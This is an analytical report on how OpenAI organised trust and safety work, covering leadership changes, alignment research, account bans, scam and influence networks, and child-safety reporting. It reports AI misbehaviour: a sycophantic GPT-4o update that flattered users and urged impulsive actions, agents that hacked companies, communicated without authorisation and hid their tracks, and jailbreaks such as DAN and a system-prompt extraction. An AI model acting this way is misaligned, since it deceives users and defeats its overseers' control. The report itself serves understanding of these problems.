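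He gave his family as the reason. OpenAI was in a "high-intensity phase", he wrote, "and so are our kids", and recent months had convinced him that he would have to put one or the other first. He planned to spend the summer teaching his children to swim and ride bikes. He also wanted to help smaller companies and people early in their careers. The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader* reports that he settled on the decision after attending TrustCon, a conference for trust and safety professionals.

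Willner cited his family as the reason for leaving, and backed up the explanation with details. *OpenAI's trust and safety lead is leaving the company* (Bonk, 2023) noted those details, and also that departing executives cite their families so often that readers tend to suspect another reason. Willner wrote that the difficulty had grown in the months after ChatGPT's launch. His family reasons are therefore hard to separate from the state of his team, because a small team on a fast-growing product is likely to create what he called a "super intense job".

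A week before Willner's departure, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an investigation into how OpenAI collected personal data and the harm ChatGPT could do by spreading false information. The timing invited speculation that he left because of the investigation, but neither TheWrap nor The Verge offered any evidence of this, and the dates alone are weak evidence. TheWrap noted that Willner didn't mention the investigation in his post.

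OpenAI called Willner's work "foundational" and said he would keep advising the company until the end of the year. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, took direct charge of his team until the company could find a successor. Willner later co-founded Zentropi, which makes tools for labelling content, according to Lawfare's *Dave Willner*.

### The search for a successor

OpenAI said it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" who would focus on "the design, development, and implementation of systems". Willner had made his name writing content policies and building teams to maintain them, but the statement describes something closer to an engineering job and doesn't mention rules or appeals. This fits the direction OpenAI was already taking, since less than a month later it published its method for using GPT-4 to apply a written policy.

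OpenAI seems not to have filled the position. *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2023), published in The Information on December 18, reported that in the weeks after Sam Altman's return as chief executive, the company "appears to have quietly abandoned" a months-long search. The board had fired Altman in November and reinstated him within days, and Murati had briefly filled in for him.

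Murati had therefore been in charge of trust and safety for about five months, on top of running OpenAI's technology. This had some advantages, since a team that reports directly to the chief technology officer can get a safeguard onto the engineers' list more easily than one several levels down. But Murati also had many other conflicting demands on her time. Fortune (2024) reported that she often had to settle arguments between OpenAI's safety researchers and its commercial staff, in which a head of trust and safety would usually take one side.

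Some developers had complained that the trust and safety team's vetting was slow, according to News Nation America's *After Dave Willner's July exit from OpenAI* (2023), which summarizes a report by The Information. OpenAI had stopped approving apps one by one in November 2022, so at least some of these complaints may have been old by July 2023.

### Who took over the work

TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), a copy of an item from The Verge, reported that OpenAI was replacing the division with three teams called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

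The headline is misleading about the order of events. OpenAI announced Superalignment, which worked on AI smarter than people, two weeks before Willner resigned. Safety Systems existed by mid-August, when Semafor interviewed Lilian Weng as the group's head for *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. So OpenAI didn't create all three groups out of Willner's old team in December. More likely, trust and safety lost its leader and existing groups took over parts of its work.

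Of the three, Safety Systems was the obvious team to handle content moderation. It worked on deploying models safely, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* says its work included protecting users' privacy and stopping models from giving false information. Weng was speaking publicly for OpenAI's moderation work less than four weeks after Willner's announcement. Preparedness scored new models for catastrophic risks before release. It could tell OpenAI that a model was too dangerous to launch, but its scores didn't help OpenAI decide whether to ban someone who was using ChatGPT to write threats.

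None of the published descriptions of the three teams mentions appeals or suspended accounts. OpenAI was still enforcing its rules about a month after The Information's report, when it barred Delphi over its Dean Phillips bot. But that case was public, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI was handling private ones.

Three later sources give a better idea of where the work ended up. Two are OpenAI job advertisements: an undated one for its Trust & Safety Operations team, and *User Safety and Risk Operations Analyst*, for a post in Dublin. The third is an account of OpenAI's safety groups that Zico Kolter, chair of its board's safety committee, gave during Elon Musk's legal battle with the company. TechYes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* summarises it.

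| Work | Group responsible | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and evaluations of models | Safety Systems | Kolter's account |
| Rules for how the models should behave | Model policy | Kolter's account |
| Investigations | Several other teams | Kolter's account |
| Complex abuse cases and applying the usage policies | Trust & Safety Operations, within the Support organisation | Job advertisement |
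| User reports, moderation, appeals and escalations | User safety and risk operations | Dublin advertisement |

The name "trust and safety" therefore remained in use after the break-up, but for a narrower job. The operations team applies the usage policies and helps update them, while other groups build the safeguards. The rules for models in the second row are separate from the usage policies.

Kolter's figure of about 200 people working on safety includes researchers who train and test models. Willner's team did not include OpenAI's alignment researchers, so the figure doesn't show how much the small trust and safety staff of 2023 has grown. It is unknown how many of the 200 work mainly on users' accounts.

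Splitting the work this way makes some problems harder to fix. Suppose the novelist from the earlier example appeals against a ban and wins. Support can restore the account, but Safety Systems has to fix the classifier if it keeps flagging thrillers, and someone in policy has to change the rule if it is badly worded. Willner could have pushed for all of these changes himself. The Dublin advertisement shows that OpenAI is aware of the difficulty, since the analyst's duties include studying trends among users and building "feedback loops" with product, engineering and policy staff.

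There is also a good argument for the split. Refusal training happens inside the model, and an enforcement team working apart from the model's developers can only respond to abuse after it happens. Making people who work on the models responsible for safeguards should stop more abuse before it reaches a reviewer, though it does not help with the cases that still get through.

OpenAI's policy work is harder to trace. Kim Malfacini, who explained the campaigning rules to reporters in 2023, worked on product policy, but it isn't clear who led that work or whether it was part of Willner's team. It's also unclear from the descriptions of the three teams who would write the usage policies from then on. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, stayed until October 2024. Fortune reported that when he left, OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, his last team there, and moved its staff to other teams.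 That team focused on how prepared the world was for far more capable AI, so disbanding it probably had little direct effect on everyday enforcement.

### Changes at the top in 2024 and 2026

Weng left OpenAI in 2024, and Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over Safety Systems. Heidecke left in July 2026, after a reorganisation placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems.

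Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also said that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product.

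Both sides have a point. A safety team close to the people who build the product hears about decisions sooner, but it also answers to someone who wants the product to ship. Murati's months in charge of trust and safety raised the same problem. Chen's argument would be more convincing with an example of a launch that the safety teams delayed or changed because of the new arrangement.

The same dispute continued in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI disputed this, but The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, also left after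 less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. The article accepts that any one of the recent exits could be normal turnover, but argues that three within weeks, including Heidecke's and the reported exit of chief futurist Joshua Achiam, raise a bigger question.

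## How trust and safety differed from alignment research

On July 5, 2023, fifteen days before Dave Willner announced that he was leaving, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control a superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. No such AI existed yet, but OpenAI thought it might arrive within the decade and gave the team four years to solve the problem, according to the company's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead the team, with 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured up to then. Most of the existing alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

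Trust and safety, meanwhile, had a small staff, and its head was about to leave. But the two groups did different jobs, and by most accounts Superalignment never got most of what OpenAI had promised it. Partly for these reasons, it is too simple to conclude from the two events that OpenAI was more interested in hypothetical machines than in its own users.

### How OpenAI divided the work

Superalignment's work added to existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, disinformation and other harms. In October 2023 OpenAI announced another team, Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry. In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) described safety as a spectrum, with the Safety Systems team at one end, worrying about people using OpenAI's products to do harm, and Superalignment at the other, worrying about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness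 focused on "bad people doing bad things with AI", which seems to overlap heavily with the work of Safety Systems.

Trust and safety differed from alignment research mainly in the scale of harm it addressed and in when the work happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published nine days after the talk, covers only catastrophes, which it defines as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or death or severe harm to many people. Under the framework, OpenAI would score new models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear arms, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

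A model that writes about as persuasively as a typical op-ed scores medium for persuasion, so OpenAI could release it. The usage policies then determine whether a campaign may use the model to write 100,000 personalised messages.

Preparedness still needed information from enforcement. For evidence on persuasion, a sample scorecard in the framework lists the share of users using the models for political persuasion and whether any electoral campaign relies on them. Somebody has to look at real accounts to find that out. But the framework lists Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research as teams for Preparedness to consult, and no trust and safety team.

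In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of dividing safety work into current models, new frontier models and superintelligence. He argued that a method that works on an earlier problem will probably fail on a later one, while a solution to a later problem only sometimes helps with an earlier one. OpenAI's teams did not stay so clearly divided. By December 2025, the company was advertising for a head of preparedness within Safety Systems, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

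### The two functions compared

| | Trust and safety | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | May this person use the product in this way? | Does the model do what its developers and users intend? |
| Source of the danger | A user's intent | The model's own behaviour |
| Time horizon | Minutes to months | Years; Superalignment gave itself four |
| Methods | Written rules, classifiers, human review, bans, appeals | Training experiments, study of a model's internals, AI that helps people check other AI |
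| Staff background | Content policy, investigations, some machine learning | Mostly machine learning research |
| Measure of success | Few violations missed and few innocent users punished | Evidence that good behaviour will carry over to new situations and stronger models |
| Typical failure | Banning a novelist, or missing the person who sends the letter | A model that passes its tests but has learned the wrong goal |

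In practice, the two fields differ most in how they measure success. A trust and safety team can check a sample of its decisions and see how many were wrong. OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't test its methods on a superintelligence, so it planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check whether its methods detected them. OpenAI also said that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that it was solved, which is a much vaguer goal than a low false positive rate.

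The staff of the two fields overlapped more than the table suggests. Integrity Institute's *GPT4* describes Todor Markov, who built moderation classifiers, as a deep learning researcher. In his December talk, Madry mentioned a "Todor" among the people he had hired for Preparedness. This was presumably Markov, in which case he had moved from content moderation to catastrophic risks.

### Where the work met

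Trust and safety and alignment research both relied on training from human feedback. It was the first of three pillars of Leike's alignment research before Superalignment, and it was also how ChatGPT learned to refuse requests. According to The Atlantic, the alignment team's work included getting models to follow instructions and to stop producing toxic text, which is also a concern for content moderators.

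OpenAI expected the method to fail on superintelligence because it depends on people being able to judge what a model produces. A reviewer who can recognize a threatening letter may have no idea whether a huge computer program, written by something much smarter, contains a hidden flaw. This limit matters much less for most content moderation, because the rules concern text that people can read and understand.

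A model that follows users' instructions can be dangerous. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that an early version was "totally amoral". When testers asked it how to kill the most people possible, it answered. The model was doing what its user wanted, which is part of what alignment researchers aim for, but no trust and safety team could have let the public use it. Developers therefore have to decide which requests a model should refuse, and they can record those decisions in a written content policy.

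A jailbreak such as DAN concerns both groups for different reasons. Trust and safety staff see a way of breaking the usage policies, and may have to decide what happens to the account. For alignment researchers, it is evidence that refusal training generalised poorly to unfamiliar requests. DAN was a small and mostly harmless example of a problem similar to one Superalignment planned to study: how training generalises to tasks that people can't supervise.

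The two groups can also disagree about whether a jailbreak is fixed. OpenAI apparently added a safeguard in late 2023. It blocked most familiar jailbreak prompts, so a trust and safety team could reasonably call it a success. An alignment researcher would want to know whether the model behind the safeguard had learned anything, and couldn't tell that from the blocked prompts.

By 2026 alignment researchers were also investigating incidents. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They describe their work at OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote with their colleague Wang after OpenAI fired all three in the autumn. Reconstructing what happened from internal records is close to what an abuse investigator does, except that they were investigating a model's actions instead of a user's.

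### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, a fault in training became a safety problem for users within days. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy.

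By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives with a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from the rewards used in training. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

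OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the model's sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both had good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI checked much less carefully for ways the model might harm ordinary users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy.

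The usual trust and safety tools would have been little help after the launch either. A user who receives flattery has broken no rule, so there is no account to suspend. The user is also unlikely to report it and may well give it a thumbs-up. Flattery is most worrying for users in distress. OpenAI acknowledged that it could affect people's mental health and that more people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

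Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's model specification has a section against sycophancy. Fortune also reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt and compared it with the version after the rollback. Pliny was an outsider using a jailbreak to investigate a training failure, though some of the differences between the two prompts may have come from OpenAI's emergency changes on Sunday night.

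OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. This brought the formal status of faults in a model's behaviour much closer to that of misuse.

### Present harms and future ones

Some people who worked on everyday abuse felt that the public debate about AI ignored them. Sahar Massachi of the Integrity Institute complained of prominent thinkers who announce that "nobody is talking about" a problem that other people work on full time. There is a strong case for putting present harms first, because the victims already exist and many of the remedies are known. For example, an automatic ban for repeat abusers needed engineers and time, not a scientific breakthrough.

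The journalist Karen Hao made a related argument about government policy in *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). Hao supported the parts of the US executive order on AI that dealt with discrimination and with testing systems before their use in sensitive settings. But the provisions on existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) seemed "stapled on" to Hao, who saw this as a sign that officials relied too heavily on companies like OpenAI for advice.

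Alignment researchers can argue that policing misuse doesn't make a model's aims safe, because bans, warnings and appeals are designed for dangers that come from people. OpenAI recognised this gap in its Preparedness Framework, where it said that for the most dangerous models it would need dependable evidence that they wouldn't start critically risky tasks unless explicitly instructed to. Catching every abusive user wouldn't provide that evidence.

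In 2023 this was mostly a hypothetical worry. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Suspending a customer's account does not stop an agent that acts against its developer's wishes. The hacks are good evidence for the alignment researchers' argument, but they also make the labels "present" and "future" less useful, because companies had to deal with them in 2026.

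Both groups had concerns about the speed of releases. The Atlantic reported that GPT-4's launch in March 2023 frustrated the alignment team. Many members, including a growing number who feared existential risk from more advanced AI, were uncomfortable with how quickly OpenAI had released the model and built it into other products, and thought their safety work had been insufficient. Hao, who wrote the article with Charlie Warzel, told Hendrix that the faction worried about existential risk saw the abuse of ChatGPT as proof that it had been right. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, so it can't show how common these views were across the company.

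OpenAI's defence of releasing models early applies to both kinds of work. OpenAI argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The DAN jailbreaks are a fairly good example of such learning. The argument is weaker when a single failure can do serious damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026. He wrote that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

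### The promised 20% of computing power

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The team had about 25 members left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised share. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but its leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute".

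Tech Brew reported that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That figure is hard to compare with the pledged 20%, because the pledge covered four years and, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had defined how to calculate it.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of the July 2023 computing power due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% |
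| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1% or 2% |

The team existed for a little over ten months, so spreading the computing power evenly would have given it slightly more than 4%. The reported 1% to 2% is less than half of that. It would fit the slowest schedule only if most of the computing power was to come later, but OpenAI disbanded the team before then. The company could have used the rest for alignment research elsewhere, though neither Kahn nor Tech Brew reports a figure from OpenAI showing that it did.

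OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike publicly, writing that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical methods for future ones. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm. Zico Kolter later included an alignment team in his description of OpenAI's safety groups and said that other teams do some of the old Superalignment research, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

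### Whether one function gained at the other's expense

The timing in July 2023 is the weakest evidence for this claim. Willner gave family reasons for leaving, and Superalignment drew its staff from the old alignment team and other researchers. The accounts of the two teams don't suggest that OpenAI moved moderators or their budget to work on superintelligence. The trust and safety staff it did reassign went to work on fraud.

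Trust and safety was also short of people to write rules, investigate accounts and answer appeals, while Superalignment was mainly short of chips. OpenAI could not have filled the vacant post of head of trust and safety by giving up a fifth of its chips. The two teams could still compete for executives' attention. Kahn's sources said that Mira Murati, who ran trust and safety after Willner left, was involved in refusing Superalignment's requests for chips, but they didn't say that she did so to help trust and safety.

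The computing power OpenAI used for safeguards is better evidence that misuse sometimes had priority. By 2025, the models that checked content against its safety policies had used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. This share can't be compared directly with Superalignment's 1% or 2%, which came from a different year and may be a share of something else. But it does suggest that OpenAI would commit a lot of computing power to safety work that helped it release a product, whereas Superalignment's research wasn't tied to a launch.

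Product work most likely took priority over both trust and safety and alignment research. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and The Atlantic described a commercial side that wanted to build on ChatGPT's momentum while safety teams tried to slow things down. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024, newer employees often came from product, sales and marketing, unlike the researchers and safety specialists who had joined earlier. Both safety functions were short of resources as the company expanded, but trust and safety had an advantage because OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT without somebody to enforce its rules.

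## Account bans for scams, covert campaigns and child abuse material

The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's safety teams had struggled that year to build an automated function to ban people who repeatedly abused ChatGPT. A simple version would count an account's violations and close it after the third. One likely difficulty is that some of those violations would be false positives. If a classifier wrongly flagged one clean message in a thousand, someone who sent 20 innocent messages a day would collect about seven false flags a year and lose the account after five months on average. Deleting flags after 30 days would help, but about 2% of such users would still reach three in any given month. With 100 million users like this, OpenAI would wrongly ban about two million of them a month. Novelists who write about violence would probably be among the first, because a classifier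 makes more mistakes with people who write about that subject.

By 2024 OpenAI had built a more cautious system, which it described in its EU report for that year. The system records each account's violations and sends warnings, though a person usually decides what gets recorded. If the misuse continues, OpenAI may close the account or cut off only the service that the user was abusing. For something as serious as uploading child sexual abuse material, OpenAI can close the account without warning the user first.

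This system checks one account at a time and relies on finding a message that looks like a violation. Organised scammers and propagandists often use many accounts, and many of their requests, such as translating a friendly message, are harmless on their own. OpenAI employs investigators to find these users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model.

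### The Cambodian scam network

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31, describes a network of ChatGPT accounts used by scammers. The scammers were very likely in Cambodia, and likely in or around Poipet, a city known for scam compounds. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI doesn't say what the lead contained, but the scammers contacted targets on WhatsApp, among other places, and those targets could report suspicious messages there.

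OpenAI also doesn't explain how it linked the accounts to each other, though it describes what their users had in common. It sorts the scammers' work into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, for which the scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to research material for fake dating profiles. The zing creates emotion through romantic language, "risk-free" investments or a bonus about to expire. In the sting, the victim pays a deposit, an activation fee or an invented fine and sends a screenshot as proof.

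A request to translate an affectionate message looks like part of a scam when it comes from a group of accounts that also make forged passports, a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and legal notices demanding fines. On its own, the same request could come from anyone in a long-distance relationship. The scammers also used ChatGPT to draft internal announcements and keep records of employees' debts and disciplinary fines, which provided more evidence against them.

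OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It estimated from the scammers' own messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses, and the total is unknown.

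Some of the people using these accounts may have been victims too. The network advertised "chatter" jobs in Poipet with free flights, meals and visas, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. Banning a worker's account deprives the compound of a tool but doesn't free the worker. The information OpenAI passed to the authorities could matter much more to the worker, though OpenAI doesn't say what the authorities did with it.

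OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an earlier Cambodian network of this kind, a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency used both people typing prompts into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot that talked to the targets.

### A Russian front organisation in Latin America

Covert political campaigns are often harder to stop with a ban because much of their work happens outside ChatGPT. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts from Russia connected to the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. The campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and influence local politics. It hired local people to interview experts and write reports, apparently without knowing they were working for a Russian operation. These employees produced most of the think tank's original content,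 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one, they described impersonating a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet did report one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

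OpenAI had to check such claims because the operators also exaggerated. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in the operators' reports, including alleged attempts to spread fake leaked recordings in Bolivia. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) adds that OpenAI rated the campaign five out of six on a scale of how far influence operations spread, higher than any operation it had previously reported.

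A content filter would not have prevented much of this, since AI produced only a minority of the fake material. The paperwork was the useful evidence. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that the "underlings" had used AI as a shortcut and that this had helped to get them caught. The ban took away their writing assistant, but publishing the think tank's name probably did more damage, because its unwitting employees and the experts they interviewed could now find out who was behind it.

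Some banned groups come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024. A year later OpenAI banned more of its accounts, this time for material aimed at Africa and the UK. The operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools, which they can still use after an OpenAI ban.

### What a count of networks leaves out

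Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025), announcing OpenAI's October 2025 report, wrote that the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. That is about two a month, at a time when ChatGPT was handling billions of messages a day. A network might be a few accounts or a compound of scammers, and OpenAI doesn't always disclose the size. For example, it didn't give the number of accounts in the October 2026 cases.

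The total also does not increase with each new case. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, about a ban in August 2026, still gives it as more than 40, although OpenAI had published several new cases by then.

Even an exact count wouldn't show how much abuse OpenAI misses. If it found 40 networks, there might have been 50 in total or 5,000. The count also goes up when OpenAI hires more investigators or another company passes on more leads. The Cambodian investigation started outside OpenAI, so either OpenAI's systems hadn't flagged those accounts or nobody there had connected them.

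Comparing two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many networks OpenAI has missed. Suppose WhatsApp, without help from OpenAI, identified 50 scam networks that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned 10 of them. OpenAI would seem to be catching about one network in five. If it had banned 40 in all, the total number of networks using ChatGPT would be around 200. This estimate is too low if both companies tend to find the same careless networks, which seems likely.

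OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and it has interests of its own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, likely from China, that posed as Americans and blamed rising electricity bills on AI data centres, which OpenAI depends on. The report acknowledges that the public was already concerned about energy prices, and it found no evidence that the posts spread beyond the operation's own activity. But OpenAI could easily have chosen not to publish a case with almost no audience if the campaign had been about something else.

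### Reports of child abuse material

OpenAI's child-safety figures are much larger. US law requires American companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that makes the reports available to the police. These reports are mandatory, unlike OpenAI's voluntary referrals to law enforcement. OpenAI says it reports both uploads of such material and requests for it.

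OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the figures for the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's earlier child-safety report gives those for the first half of 2025. The 2024 figures come from *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

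The number of reports rose 79-fold between 2024 and 2025. In August 2025, the head of ChatGPT said that weekly users had quadrupled in a year, so user growth explains only a small part of the increase. The amount of content reported rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and one a year later, so OpenAI may have started to file separate reports for material that it would once have reported together.

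From 2025 to 2026, reports rose by 69%. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026, so OpenAI sent roughly a quarter fewer reports per user. This could be because a smaller share of users attempted this kind of abuse, or because detection failed to keep up with new users and new features.

None of these figures shows the number of offenders. OpenAI may send several reports about one person, and it sends supplemental reports when it has more information about a serious case, such as continuing abuse of a child. The same image can also appear in several accounts.

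Data from other companies shows that such totals can be misleading. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI that year, of which Amazon sent more than 1.1 million. Amazon's reports concerned suspected abuse images in data for training AI, and contained nothing that could help find an offender or victim. NCMEC also names 12 companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence had happened. The list includes Amazon's AI division, Character Technologies and xAI but not OpenAI, which is modest evidence that police can use a larger share of OpenAI's reports than of theirs.

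It is especially hard to measure how much child sexual abuse material OpenAI's safeguards miss. Researchers normally test a safeguard by trying to get past it, but US law prohibits creating or possessing this material, even for a test. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that this makes its safety measures harder to validate, and the company has supported a New York bill to protect responsible testing.

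### Warnings and temporary suspensions

Under the policy in that same September 2025 statement, OpenAI's child safety team would report every upload or request to NCMEC and immediately ban the account. On apps that other companies had built on its models, OpenAI would alert the developer, who was expected to ban the user. If the problem persisted, OpenAI would ban the developer.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced temporary suspensions as part of a more gradual response. ChatGPT now also warns users that sexualising children causes harm even when the material is artificial, and refers them to specialist help. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026), repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, permanent closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

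News reports disagree about the length of the first suspension. Infobae, Kumari and The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) all give it as 24 hours. Business Today, which relies on OpenAI's help page, reports that the company hasn't specified a standard 24-hour period and that only some warnings come with a suspension. Users learn the length of their suspension by email. Acknowledging the warning or filing an appeal doesn't end the suspension.

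The measures apply to personal accounts in ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, on the web and in the mobile apps. They don't yet cover:

- Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces
- voice mode
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- the desktop apps

Requests for abuse material still break the rules in all of these, and OpenAI has other ways to detect and ban people there. But someone who makes such a request by voice won't get the new warning or helpline referral. People who use ChatGPT without signing in may see the warning, but OpenAI has no account to suspend, so a suspended user could presumably sign out and carry on, at least until the next warning.

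The case for warning people first is that some of them will stop. OpenAI designed the approach with groups that work to prevent child sexual abuse, including Britain's Lucy Faithfull Foundation, whose Stop It Now helpline already gets frequent calls from people referred by AI chatbots. Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a test of the deterrent messages. If OpenAI bans people without a warning, they may move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards and never hear about the helpline. But determined offenders now learn that OpenAI has noticed them, and may get another chance. The approach's success depends largely on how quickly OpenAI moves from a suspension to a ban, and the steps it announced don't specify a number of violations.

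A short suspension also reduces the harm from mistakes, because a user the software wrongly flags loses a day of access instead of years of saved conversations.

### What OpenAI counts in its EU reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies like OpenAI to publish regular reports on their moderation. OpenAI put its 2025 counts in spreadsheets, and the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains them. The explanations matter because several categories don't mean what a reader would expect.

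OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so a user who got an email and kept full access is in the same category as one who was locked out. It can also count several actions for one piece of content. Suppose that in one year OpenAI sent 900 warnings, removed 100 GPTs and closed the accounts of the 100 people who made them. It would report 1,100 actions, including 900 suspensions, although only 100 people lost their accounts.

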